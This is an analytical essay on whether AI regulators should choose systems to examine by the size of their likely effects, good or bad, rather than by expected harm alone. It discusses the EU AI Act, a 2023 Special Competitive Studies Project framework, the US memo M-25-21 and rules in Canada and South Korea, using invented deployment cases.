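# Should AI oversight scale with the size of an impact, whether good or bad?

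## What it means to let the size of an effect, not its harm, trigger oversight

AI regulators cannot examine every system that companies and public bodies deploy, so they need a rule for choosing which ones to examine. Most existing rules are based on expected harm. A less common view is that regulators should choose systems by the size of their likely effects, good or bad. A very promising system would then deserve examination for much the same reason as a very dangerous one.

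Suppose a group of hospitals is about to install an AI system that its developers expect to save a hundred lives a year, and an insurer is about to install one that will make care cheaper but, on the best available estimate, cause a hundred deaths a year. Almost everyone would agree that a regulator should examine the insurer's system. If nobody has described a serious way for the hospitals' system to hurt patients, a rule that counts only harm gives the regulator no reason to examine it. Yet the forecast of a hundred lives saved is as large a claim as the forecast of a hundred deaths, and it may rest on equally thin evidence. If it is wrong by a wide enough margin, the hospitals' system will kill people.

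A few terms help here. A trigger is the condition that decides whether anyone examines a deployment at all. Scrutiny is the examination that follows: testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring or approval. The sign of an effect is whether it is good or bad compared with not deploying the system. A harm-only trigger counts just the probability and severity of harm, while a sign-neutral trigger counts how large an effect is, whether good or bad. (The idea has backers in policy circles: in 2023 the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, proposed that regulators count large benefits as a reason to look.)

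### How risk came to mean harm

Harm-only triggers come from risk-based regulation, which follows the principle "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules" (Ebers, 2024, *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*). Much therefore depends on how risk is defined. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines it by how probable a harm is and how severe it would be (European Commission, *Article 3*). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same words, "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm."

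The usual risk calculation, which Kaminski describes in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), multiplies the probability of a harm by its severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would kill 500 people counts as 0.5 expected deaths. The calculation leaves out benefits, so a system with that accident risk scores the same whether it saves nobody or ten thousand people.

The formula comes from product safety. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) traces it to ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many international standards on dangerous products. *Risk*, from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), quotes a near-identical definition from the EU's 2023 regulation on general product safety. The formula leaves out nothing important for a toaster, because any buyer can tell whether it makes toast and the open question is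 whether it will electrocute someone. The benefit of a new diagnostic AI, however, may be unproven.

Lawmakers still had practical reasons for building AI rules on this basis. Kaminski, a law professor who is mostly critical of the approach, summarizes them. Suing after an injury works badly for AI because the systems are opaque, victims struggle to prove what caused the injury, and even the programmers may not foresee what a system will do. Some harms take years to surface, and the companies that cause them may have little incentive to pay for prevention. Rules that apply before release can change a system's design for everyone at once. Ebers, whose research had support from a technology trade association, adds that the proportionality principle in the EU's treaties forbids it to impose more burden than its aims require, and that sorting by risk lets regulators leave most software alone.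 *Risk levels*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists spam filters, product suggestions, customer service chatbots and computer games among the applications that face minimal rules or none.

The approach has spread well beyond Europe. In a longer working-paper version of the same article, Ebers calls it the dominant strategy worldwide, citing, among other things, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed in 2023, the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, a Council of Europe convention and a Brazilian bill. A lawyer quoted in the International Bar Association's *Setting the standards for AI* says South Korea also assigns duties by the severity of potential harm.

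Benefits are in the background of risk regulation. Kaminski writes that people undertake risks "in the name of benefits", and adds in Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* that choosing risk regulation already entails a choice to develop and use AI. The expected benefit is thus the reason for having the system, and regulators ask what might go wrong, mostly leaving it to others to judge whether the benefit will occur.

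The word "risk" can cover good outcomes as well as bad ones. Economists sometimes use it for variability in either direction. The international standard ISO 31000, which ERA's *Risk* also quotes, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether positive, negative or both. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) followed ISO when it wrote its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) explains that a broader definition offers a fuller view of what AI might do, including the good outcomes people build it for. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) keeps the two-sided definition, but it notes that risk management "processes generally address negative impacts", and all its examples are harms.

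Touzet and colleagues prefer to leave potential benefits out of the definition of risk. They report that many experts disagree with ISO on this, and note that ISO 31000 concerns organisations managing their own affairs, whereas the risks of advanced AI fall on society at large. These are fair points about vocabulary, but they don't settle what should trigger scrutiny. A regulator can reserve the word "risk" for harm and still choose to examine a deployment because it is expected to do a great deal of good.

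### Whether to look, how hard to look, and whether to allow

A regulator makes three decisions about a deployment: whether to examine it, how closely to examine it, and whether to allow it. The trigger settles only the first, so examining a promising system need not mean holding it back. A regulator could review the hospitals' system for two weeks and then approve it enthusiastically.

Common definitions combine these decisions. Bengio and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risks and also triggers risk management actions, so the same limit is both the trigger and the standard for approval. The AI Act's tiers have a similar effect. They ban uses classed as unacceptable risk, impose duties on those classed as high-risk, and require almost no scrutiny of those classed as minimal-risk. NIST separates two of the decisions more clearly. Its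 framework helps an organisation rank risks, which bears on how closely to examine them, but does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate, which bears on whether to go ahead.

The trigger matters more than its modest role suggests, because it determines whether anyone gathers the evidence that the other two decisions need. Ebers observes that the AI Act requires a risk management system only for systems the law already classes as high-risk, mostly through a fixed list. A companion robot for elderly people in care can fall outside that class if it doesn't count as a medical device, though Ebers thinks such robots pose numerous risks to their users. A mistaken decision not to examine a system may also be harder to correct than a mistaken decision to allow one, because it may leave no record for someone to reopen.

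Benefits already count in some approval decisions. Ebers explains that European rules on medical devices let a manufacturer argue that a device's benefits outweigh its risks, so a regulator may accept an opaque diagnostic model if it performs well enough. Under a sign-neutral trigger, a large expected benefit would also count earlier, as a reason to examine the device. These two uses are consistent because examining a device is a separate decision from allowing it, and the benefit can support approval once the evidence confirms it.

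### What "size" measures

"Scrutiny should follow size" is still not a usable rule, because size can mean at least three things, and they come apart.

One measure is the expected net effect, which is the benefits minus the harms, averaged over the possible outcomes. The hospitals' system has an expected net effect of +100 lives a year, and the insurer's has −100. Developers tend to advertise this number, and it is the easiest to put in a headline.

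Gross effects count benefits and harms separately. Suppose a stroke system saves 1,000 people a year by spotting strokes early and kills 900 by sending ambulances past the nearest hospital. Its net effect is +100, the same as that of a tool that saves 100 people and hurts nobody, but its gross effects total 1,900 lives, against 100 for the other tool. Netting, which means letting benefits cancel harms when deciding whether scrutiny is needed, makes the two tools look identical. Kaminski warns that in risk analysis generally, a large collective gain may hide even immense harms to individuals. Some harms can't be netted at all. Ebers argues that a fundamental right is either violated or not, which leaves no obvious way to weigh one person's violated right against another person's better diagnosis.

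Counting gross harm also narrows the disagreement between the two triggers. A harm-only trigger that did so would catch the stroke system for its 900 deaths alone. The two triggers would disagree only over deployments with large expected benefits and small foreseen harms. Most of the dispute is about how many such deployments there are and whether they are as harmless as they look.

Another quantity is spread, which is how far the true effect could plausibly lie from the estimate. It is usually measured by the standard deviation. For a bell-shaped range of possibilities, about two-thirds lie within one standard deviation of the average. Spread doesn't depend on whether an effect is good or bad, so an uncertain benefit and an uncertain harm can have the same spread. It can also be small when the expected effect is huge, as with a vaccine tested in several good trials. Defenders of harm-based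 rules can use spread too. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, for instance, proposes matching the Act's requirements to the uncertainty of risks as well as their severity.

The spread of possible outcomes is hard to estimate for advanced AI. Touzet and colleagues describe a field with little historical data, where outside researchers often lack access to the models and developers have no blueprint from which to predict behaviour. Ebers repeats the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risks, which have known probabilities, and uncertainties, which do not. Using a standard deviation treats every uncertainty as a risk. For a novel system, the figure is an educated guess that leaves out surprises nobody has thought of.

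### The argument in four premises

The case for a sign-neutral trigger runs as follows.

P1. Developers and regulators often misjudge large expected benefits, sometimes in sign.

P2. Large benefits and large harms often have one source.

P3. Visible benefit makes failures harder to see.

P4. A check is usually worth its delay.

Therefore, scrutiny should follow size.

P1 is a claim about forecasts. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in AI, meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict either a system's real-world usefulness or its risk. The worst case is a sign error, in which an effect forecast to be good turns out to be bad. People may misjudge large benefits more often than small ones, but P1 does not depend on this, because the same proportional error has greater consequences when the effect is larger.

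P2 concerns what a system can do. Bengio and colleagues use the term "dual-use science" for research that can be used for good but also misused, for example in weapons. They report that several developers added safeguards to new models after failing to rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons. Anyone who rejects P2 must believe that the dangerous part of an ability can usually be cleanly separated from the useful part. If it can't, a large promised benefit is evidence of a large possible harm, even when nobody has described that harm yet.

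P3 is about what people notice after deployment. NIST cautions that people may assume AI systems work well in all settings. Kaminski recounts a case in which large American health systems and insurers used an algorithm to find high-risk patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's costs as a surrogate measure of need, meaning an easily measured stand-in for it. Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the algorithm rated Black patients healthier than they were and cut the number of them it flagged for extra care by more than half. A hospital that checked only how well the algorithm predicted costs would have had no cause for alarm.

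P4 moves from "there is something to find" to "someone should look", and it is the premise most open to attack. Looking takes time, and whether the delay does harm depends on whether the system's effect is good or bad, which the trigger was meant to ignore. At a hundred lives a year, each month of delay loses about eight lives if the hospitals' forecast is right, while a month's delay to the insurer's system saves about eight. Ebers makes a version of this point, citing the European Parliament's description of the underuse of AI as a "major threat".

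The reply depends on the value of information, meaning how much better a decision is likely to turn out if someone answers a question first. A check that could stop a harmful system, or reveal how to fix one, may be worth the weeks it takes. Some scrutiny causes no delay, because monitoring can run while the hospitals' system is already treating patients. P4 is much easier to defend for monitoring than for a licence that holds the system back until the regulator has finished.

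P1, P2 and P3 could each supply a reason to look, but P4 depends on at least one of them holding. If all three failed for some class of deployments, P4 would fail for that class too, because a check that never finds anything is not worth even a short delay. The first three also differ in how they bear on the meaning of size. P1 best fits size as spread, P2 fits size as gross effects, and P3 is more a reason to keep watching after launch than a reason to measure size in any particular way. None of the four premises implies that a regulator should be slower to approve a system because its expected benefits are large.

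This section compares triggers by applying each one to the same four invented deployments. The figures are net lives saved per year, relative to not deploying.

| Case | Deployment | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A well-tested stroke triage tool, which ranks patients by urgency | +100 | 50 |
| B | A new diagnostic tool with thin evidence behind it | +100 | 100 |
| C | A cost-cutting care tool | −100 | 100 |
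| D | A scheduling tool | +1 | 1 |

A and B have the same expected benefit, but B's is less certain. The range within one standard deviation of the mean is 50 to 150 lives for A and zero to 200 for B. C has the same expected size and spread as B, but the opposite sign. D is as uncertain as B in proportion to its mean, but a hundredth as many lives are at stake. The table gives only net figures, so it doesn't show whether A saves a hundred people and harms nobody or saves a thousand and loses nine hundred.

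## A 2023 proposal that counts large benefits as a reason for regulators to look

The *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases* (2023) is a procedure that regulators could follow to decide which uses of AI deserve their attention, and it comes close to treating large benefits and large harms alike as reasons to look. Staff at the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt backs, wrote it with staff at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. They held roundtables with regulators, academics, civil society leaders and companies while developing it.

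They start from the principle that regulators should concentrate on the uses of AI that will matter most to society, "whether beneficial or harmful". They trace this principle to a Special Competitive Studies Project report from the year before, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*, but the benefits seem to have been added later. The report wanted the United States to shape the "most impactful" technologies, but the sorting tool it called for was meant to find uses that could cause "major harm", such as widespread discrimination, so that the government could restrict them.

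According to Axios' *A new way to classify powerful AI*, the authors worried that the risk categories in the draft EU AI Act were too rigid and took no account of AI's benefits. They wanted something that regulators could update more easily than legislators can amend a law, and they contrasted their own method with the Act's "static list of technologies and applications". (They still call the method risk-based, and their one-page summary describes it as aligned with the Act.)

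Rama Elluru, SCSP's senior director for society, told Axios that failing to reap the benefits of AI is "actually a big harm in itself". Her reasoning differs from that behind the first three premises above. Elluru worries that society will miss out on a real benefit, while P1 is the concern that the benefit may not be real. Either concern would lead a regulator to look at the hospitals' system from the previous section, but a regulator with Elluru's concern would ask how to get it into more hospitals, while one with P1's would ask whether it works.

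### From first filter to final score

A regulator can begin the process when it foresees a new application, when someone is developing or proposing one, or after an existing system has had a very large effect. According to the one-page summary from the Special Competitive Studies Project, that effect may be beneficial or harmful, so a system that has already done a great deal of good could prompt a review.

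The process starts with a quick filter. The regulator asks whether the use has foreseeable harms that could significantly affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or benefits so substantial that they "should overwhelmingly incentivize" its development and use. If the answer to both is no, the assessment stops there, ideally with a written record of the reasons. The bar is higher for benefits, since a harm only has to be significant and a benefit has to be overwhelming. (A shorter description of the same step drops this difference and mentions only foreseeable harms or benefits.)

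A use that passes the filter gets two parallel assessments, one of its harms and one of its benefits. The authors supply ten categories of each, in matching pairs:

- physical injury and physical health
- emotional or psychological injury and emotional or psychological health
- opportunity loss and opportunity access
- economic loss and economic access
- liberty loss and liberty protection
- privacy loss and privacy protection
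- negative and positive environmental impact
- manipulation and incentivization, which means encouraging beneficial choices
- social detriment and social improvement
- operational degradation and operational improvement

The proposal's harms are adapted from a list by Microsoft, and its benefits come from a literature review. Each category has examples, such as medical misdiagnosis under physical injury and more accurate diagnosis under physical health.

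Reviewers then rate each relevant harm and benefit on several factors, either in words or on a scale from 1 to 5. The table below gives all the factors, with invented ratings for case B, the new diagnostic tool with little evidence behind it. In this example, the reviewers accept the developer's forecast, and doctors will still read every scan themselves, so nobody can see a serious way for the tool to hurt patients.

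| Factor | What the reviewers judge | Benefit: better diagnosis | Harm: misdiagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | How acutely the effect touches a group | 5 | 2 |
| Scope | How broadly it spreads across groups | 4 | 2 |
| Duration | How long it lasts | 5 | 2 |
| Proportionality (benefits) or disproportionality (harms) | How evenly groups share the benefit, or how unevenly the harm falls | 4 | 1 |
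| Probability | How likely it is, and whether it has happened before | 4 | 1 |
| Frequency | How often people would experience it | 5 | 1 |
| Lack of detectability | How likely it is that nobody will find and correct a fault in time | not asked | 2 |
| Lack of optionality | How little choice people have about being subject to the system | not asked | 2 |

The first four factors make up the severity of a harm or the impact of a benefit, and the rest make up its likelihood. For each group, reviewers divide the sum of the ratings by the highest possible sum, and then they multiply the two results:

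Benefit: 18/20 × 9/10 = 0.81

Harm: 7/20 × 6/20 ≈ 0.11

A category's score is the average of the scores inside it. Here each category has a single entry, so the averages are also 0.81 for benefit and 0.11 for harm. If the regulator has set a threshold of 0.7, only the benefit score is high enough to bring the tool to the regulator's attention.

The proposal leaves each regulator to set the threshold and the rule for applying it. It offers seven sample questions for deciding whether a use is highly consequential. Three are about harm alone, two are about weighing harms against benefits, one is about benefits that might "overwhelmingly incentivize development or use" despite the harms, and one is about small harms and benefits that add up.

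Of the seven questions, only the one about overwhelming benefits would clearly catch the diagnostic tool. Under the two questions that weigh harms against benefits, a larger benefit makes a system less likely to count as highly consequential, whereas a sign-neutral trigger would make it more likely. These two questions also let benefits offset harms, so the stroke system from the previous section could escape notice despite its 900 deaths. Under the proposal, a single harm or benefit can also be enough, so a regulator could use it to build a sign-neutral trigger. Another regulator could choose only the three harm questions, follow the rest of the instructions, and end up with a harm-only trigger for the final decision.

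After the decision, regulators periodically check whether their list of highly consequential uses is still right, because a system may change or people may start using it differently. The proposal leaves open who should do this monitoring. Companies could report to the regulator, as they do with defective products, or the regulator could do it itself. The proposal also recommends a registry of the uses that regulators have assessed, where members of the public could comment. The registry would have exceptions for national security and industry secrets.

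### What the benefit score leaves out

Reviewers rate a harm partly by whether anyone would discover the fault in time. They don't ask the equivalent question about a benefit, so the diagnostic tool's score of 0.81 doesn't reflect whether the hospital would notice if the tool stopped improving diagnoses, or had never improved them. If P3 is correct that visible benefit makes failures harder to see, whether anyone would notice is one of the most important questions to ask about a promising system. Reviewers also don't ask about choice when they rate a benefit, although patients may have no more say over a helpful tool than over a harmful one.

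A more serious problem is that doubt about a benefit lowers its score. The diagnostic tool got a 4 for probability because the reviewers trusted its developer. If they gave it a 2 because the evidence is thin, its benefit score would drop from 0.81 to 0.63, below the threshold. Case A, the well-tested triage tool, would get 0.90 with a 5 for probability and the same ratings otherwise. The regulator would then examine the tool that researchers have already tested and ignore the one they haven't, which is backwards for anyone who accepts P1. The missing questions make this worse. Probability is half of a benefit's likelihood score but only a quarter of a harm's, so the same doubt lowers the benefit's likelihood score by twice as much.

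Adding detectability to the benefit side would help a little. If the reviewers gave the tool a 5 because nobody would notice its failure, its likelihood would become 12/15 and its benefit score 0.72, just enough to bring it back to the regulator's attention. But a regulator who used the same score to decide what to fund would then favour benefits because they are hard to verify. Recording the size of a benefit and the doubts about it as two separate numbers would be better.

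*Particip-AI* (2024), a survey method for anticipating future uses of AI, shows one way to ask about those doubts. Participants described the benefits of a use and, separately from the harms of misuse, the harms that would follow if the technology performed poorly. The harms of poor performance they mentioned most often were economic (33.6%) and physical (29.8%). A regulator could ask doctors and patients the same question about the diagnostic tool.

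The arithmetic also has weaknesses, which affect harms as well as benefits. The authors warn that a rating of 4 is not exactly twice a rating of 2, yet their formula adds, divides and multiplies the ratings as if it were. The lowest possible score, with a 1 for every factor, is 0.04. The greatest imaginable benefit can therefore score only 25 times as high as the most trivial one, while case B's forecast is 100 times as large as case D's.

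Averaging can also hide a large effect. The proposal lists four examples of physical health benefits, and the reviewers skipped three of them. If they had given those three the minimum score instead, the category's average would have fallen from 0.81 to about 0.23. A regulator can avoid this by using weights or totals, which the proposal allows.

Some of the scoring guidance also mixes the size of a benefit with the precautions around it. Reviewers may give physical health a 5 if there are clear signs that the system can improve it, or if it comes with sufficient warnings about its dangers. Such warnings are useful, but they aren't evidence that the system greatly improves health.

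### A reason to check, or a reason to help

The authors deliberately say little about what should happen to a use once a regulator has found it highly consequential. In the release statement from the Special Competitive Studies Project, Elluru listed encouraging the use, mitigating its harms and banning it as possible responses. The authors' examples of regulating a benefit are funding it and considering whether everyone should have fair access to it. If the benefits outweigh the harms, the regulator may let the use go ahead "or perhaps even" encourage it. The framework never requires anyone to test whether the forecast benefit is real, so it clearly supports sign-neutral attention but gives much weaker support to sign-neutral scrutiny.

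It does provide some scrutiny. Once the diagnostic tool passes the first filter because of its benefits, reviewers must work through ten categories of harm, and they may think of a failure that nobody had described. A harm-only filter would have dismissed the tool before that review. The proposal also calls for contributions from the public and from experts in several disciplines. Still, this is mostly a review on paper. The authors acknowledge that assessments made before deployment may have to rely on limited information and hypothetical assumptions. A developer's optimistic forecast is hardest to challenge under those conditions.

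The Special Competitive Studies Project's later memo to the US president, *AI Governance* (2025), leans further towards helping beneficial projects. It repeats the principle and cites the 2023 framework as a model, then recommends faster approval for high-consequence projects, especially where AI could bring immediate scientific gains, as in drug discovery and clean energy. Agencies would coordinate to remove duplicate reviews. A fast review can still be careful, and removing duplicates does no harm if one good review remains. But the memo treats a large expected benefit as a reason for speed, and does not recommend any extra checking of that benefit.

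### Little uptake and few successors

No regulator appears to have adopted the framework since 2023, and nobody appears to have published a critique of it. The only outside coverage seems to be the Axios article and a summary in the trade publication OODA Loop, *Assessing LLM Opportunities and “Highly Consequential” LLM Use Cases*. This makes it hard to know how the scoring would work in practice, or whether two groups of reviewers would give the same system similar ratings.

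Later proposals for triggers based on the size of an effect, whether good or bad, are also scarce. The closest is *Integrating ESG and AI* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024), which draws on engagements with 28 companies to give investors a method for judging how a company's use of AI affects the environment, society and the company's own governance. Its impact rating counts the topics that a use affects, whether for better, for worse or both. Because the rating counts topics, a use with slight effects on six topics could outrank one with an enormous effect on a single topic. The method also guides investors in questioning companies and gives regulators no reason to step in.

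Other writers give benefits or scale a different role. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Defining High-Risk, High-Reward AI*, written when the EU's AI Act was still a draft, recommends stricter requirements for high-risk uses, but not so strict that they rule out uses with high rewards. Regulators would base their scrutiny on risk and treat rewards as a reason for restraint. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) proposes considering several dimensions when deciding which systems to regulate, and suggests that the number of users may matter more for companies that deploy AI than for those that develop it. Once a system is regulated, regulators would still expect more of a company as the potential harm and the company's resources increase.

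*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) offers a precedent from finance. Under American law, banks with at least $250 billion in assets face heightened scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. The threshold applies to well-run and badly run banks alike, though it exists because of the damage a large bank could do to the financial system. The report adds that a useful threshold for AI has to compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure. That compromise is much easier for banks because their assets are on their balance sheets. A regulator who wants to know how many lives a new diagnostic tool will save has to start from the developer's own forecast.

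## How AI rules in force treat large expected benefits

Some governments already select AI systems for scrutiny without first showing that they are dangerous. An American rule for federal agencies covers systems with significant effects, and rules in Europe and California cover models based on how much computation was used to train them. Some provisions of the EU's AI Act, however, treat a large expected benefit as a reason for less scrutiny.

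### The American rule on "significant effect"

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), better known by its number, M-25-21, governs how American federal agencies use AI. (OMB is the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees the agencies for the president.) Agencies must follow a set of minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if an agency uses its output as "a principal basis" for what it decides or does, and the result has a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of the following:

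- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, such as valuable property and classified information

This definition covers good effects as well as bad ones. Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs wanted its hospitals to install the system from the first section whose developers expect it to save a hundred lives a year. Saving those lives would be a significant effect on human health, so the system could count as high-impact even if nobody had described a way for it to hurt patients. The insurer's system could also count if a public insurance programme used it to allocate care.

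The definition, however, is only loosely tied to size. Because of the word "or", a legally binding decision qualifies even when little is at stake. The definition also doesn't grade impacts by size, so a system that saves ten lives has the same status as one that saves ten thousand.

OMB lists 15 categories of AI use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Most are defined by an activity, with no mention of injury or danger. They include diagnosing patients, allocating care under public insurance, deciding who gets federal loans or public housing, hiring federal employees, forecasting crime, and translating languages when the result directly informs an agency's decision. Three do depend on danger: robots and vehicles that could seriously injure people, attack or defence measures that could do so, and work on equipment or infrastructure whose failure would put people at significant risk.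 A list of activities is much easier to apply than a forecast of lives saved, because an agency knows it is using AI to diagnose patients long before it knows how well the AI performs.

An official can overcome the presumption by documenting that a particular use does not meet the definition. In deciding this, agencies "should evaluate the AI's specific output and its potential risks", so potential harm again affects whether a use counts as high-impact. An official who saw no risk in the veterans' system might decide that it was not high-impact, despite the hundred lives at stake. But OMB includes "efficacy" among the risks of using AI and "ineffective" outputs among the causes of those risks, so a serious chance that the system would save nobody is a risk under OMB's definition.

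Agencies can also avoid the high-impact label if an AI tool's output is not "a principal basis" for a decision. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), guidance from the government's personnel office, applies this test to hiring. If an official reads an applicant's documents and reaches an independent conclusion, an AI summary of those documents is generally not a principal basis for the decision, so the tool is not high-impact. The tool is high-impact if officials merely ratify its output.

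The same reasoning would probably exempt case B, the new diagnostic tool, as long as doctors read every scan themselves, no matter how many lives the tool might save. OPM sensibly bases its test on what officials do, so a formal sign-off is not enough. But if the tool performs well for a year, busy doctors may start accepting its answers without reading the scans themselves, and it would then become high-impact without any change to the software. If P3 is right that visible benefit makes failures harder to see, this is also when the hospital is least likely to re-examine the tool.

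### What agencies must do about high-impact AI

The seven minimum practices require agencies to test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the system, train its operators, keep humans in charge, offer people a way to appeal, and collect feedback from users and the public.

The first two cover benefits as well as harms. When an agency prepares its tests, it must identify the benefits it expects. Its impact assessment must then give the system's purpose and "its expected benefit, supported by specific metrics or qualitative analysis", compared with how the agency already does the work. The assessment must also cover the potential impacts of not using AI, which include the benefits lost if a good system goes unused.

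Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to requiring someone to examine a benefit. Staff at the veterans' hospitals would have to write down what they expected the system to achieve and why, and someone in the agency who had not worked on the system's development would review the assessment. The hospitals also could not easily rely on a surrogate measure, because OMB tells agencies to use target variables that anticipate real-world outcomes. For example, an algorithm would be open to challenge if it predicted patients' costs when the hospitals wanted to predict their health.

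The requirement is still fairly weak. An agency can offer "qualitative analysis" instead of metrics, and a few optimistic paragraphs might be enough. OMB sets no minimum benefit, and the reviewer works for the agency that wants the system. But once the expected benefit is written down, people can later check results against it. Each agency's chief AI officer must set up ways to measure how effective its high-impact systems are, and the agency must have a plan to stop using one that performs badly.

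OMB gave agencies until April 2026 to document the minimum practices in M-25-21, and OPM's guidance confirms that the memo still governed federal hiring in late August. The memo does not apply to private hospitals, national security systems or most research, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices.

Pilot programmes are also exempt if their "scale and duration" are "limited" and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still let people opt out where possible and follow the minimum practices where practicable. This exemption does depend on size, since a trial on one ward can't save or kill many people, but OMB does not define "limited". A good pilot is also one of the best ways to find out whether a benefit is real, though an agency that doesn't measure carefully could learn little from one.

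The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement after finding that it "would increase risks to safety or rights overall" or would seriously impede critical operations. A large expected benefit could support such a waiver. If the forecast for the veterans' system is right, delaying it would lead to deaths, so an official could argue that the testing itself is dangerous. But the official would be relying on the same forecast that the tests were meant to check. As some protection against careless waivers, OMB requires the chief AI officer to make the decision personally, report it to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

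### Impact in Canada and South Korea

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which also covers the government's own systems, has four impact levels, whereas M-25-21 has a single threshold. Federal departments' answers to a questionnaire determine a system's level. Decisions at Level I have little or no impact on rights, health, economic interests or ecosystems, and their effects are usually brief and reversible. Decisions at Level IV have very high impacts that are usually permanent. The requirements become stricter as the level rises, so the Canadian scheme partly determines how closely a system is examined.

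The word "impact" is neutral, but the emphasis on whether an effect can be reversed suggests a concern with harm, since a permanent cure is no more worrying than a temporary one. Reversibility could still matter when a benefit is uncertain. For example, a hospital that has dismissed its radiologists will find it hard to go back if the tool that replaced them performs worse than expected.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to private companies too. It defines high-impact AI as systems in listed fields, such as healthcare, energy, hiring and lending, that may significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights, or may endanger them. Because either a significant effect or a danger is enough, a literal reading would include a diagnostic tool that everyone expects to help. However, the lawyer quoted by the International Bar Association described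 the Korean duties as depending on the severity of potential harm. If regulators read the law the same way, the definition's reference to significant effects will make little practical difference.

### When benefit reduces scrutiny in the EU

The EU AI Act's high-risk category depends partly on a list of uses, Annex III, which the European Commission can amend. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use only if it falls within an area already on the list and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that posed by the uses already there. The Commission could not add a use just because it promised enormous benefits.

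The Commission must consider 11 criteria when it judges this risk. Most concern harm or factors that make it more likely, such as how many people the system could affect and whether they can opt out. One criterion is "the magnitude and likelihood of benefit" to individuals, groups or society. The article does not specify whether a large benefit counts for or against listing. It presumably counts against, because the Commission is judging whether the risk of harm is high enough, and a large benefit can hardly raise that risk. Of two uses with the same risks, the Commission would then be less likely to list the one with the larger expected benefit. The same criteria apply when the Commission considers removing a use from the list, though it can do so only if the use no longer poses significant risks.

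This criterion is the opposite of a sign-neutral trigger, and it should worry anyone who accepts P1, because an untested forecast of benefit can make testing less likely. It handles doubt better than the Special Competitive Studies Project's scoring, because the Commission must consider how likely a benefit is. Weak evidence therefore makes the benefit count for less and listing more likely. Case A, the well-tested triage tool, would get more leniency than case B, as it should. The criterion fails when a developer persuades the Commission that a doubtful benefit is nearly certain.

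None of the rules described above apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but will now apply from December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The regulation did not change the wording of Article 7.

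The omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a regulated product is high-risk. Lawmakers wanted the definition to cover only AI that could harm people or property. AI used solely for purposes like convenience or service efficiency no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The scheduling tool in Case D would probably not qualify.

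A safety component can also be something whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. AI that stops a lift's doors from closing on passengers is a safety component because it is meant to protect them. People rely on it, so they can get hurt if it fails. Under this part of the law, an intended benefit is a reason for scrutiny, but only when the benefit is protection from danger.

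The EU AI Act normally requires a high-risk system to go through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the law's requirements, before anyone sells or uses it. Under Article 46, a national authority can permit the sale or use of a specific system before the assessment is finished "for exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life and health", or to protect the environment or key industrial and infrastructural assets. The permission lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues.

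During an epidemic, hospitals might get permission to use a promising diagnostic tool at once. A routine promise of better care would probably not be exceptional enough. Such permission is a milder concession than an American waiver because the tool is still assessed, but the authority must judge the developer's claim before the evidence is available.

### Computation and users as stand-ins for effect

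Some rules avoid forecasting effects by counting something easier to measure. The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 51, regulators presume that such a model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. The Act automatically classifies a model with these capabilities as one with systemic risk, so nobody has to show that it has harmed anyone or is likely to.

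California's frontier model law, SB 53, has a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations (Schwab, Naidoo et al., *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026).

Regulators can apply these thresholds without knowing whether a model will do more good than harm. This is useful because a general-purpose model may help one person design a medicine and another write fraudulent emails. Such models fit P2 well, the premise that large benefits and large harms often have the same source. Developers also know how much computation they used before they release a model, when they can only guess at its effects. *Recital 111*, part of the AI Act's preamble and available on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, says that people may understand a model's full abilities better once it is on the market, and treats computation as one approximation of those abilities.

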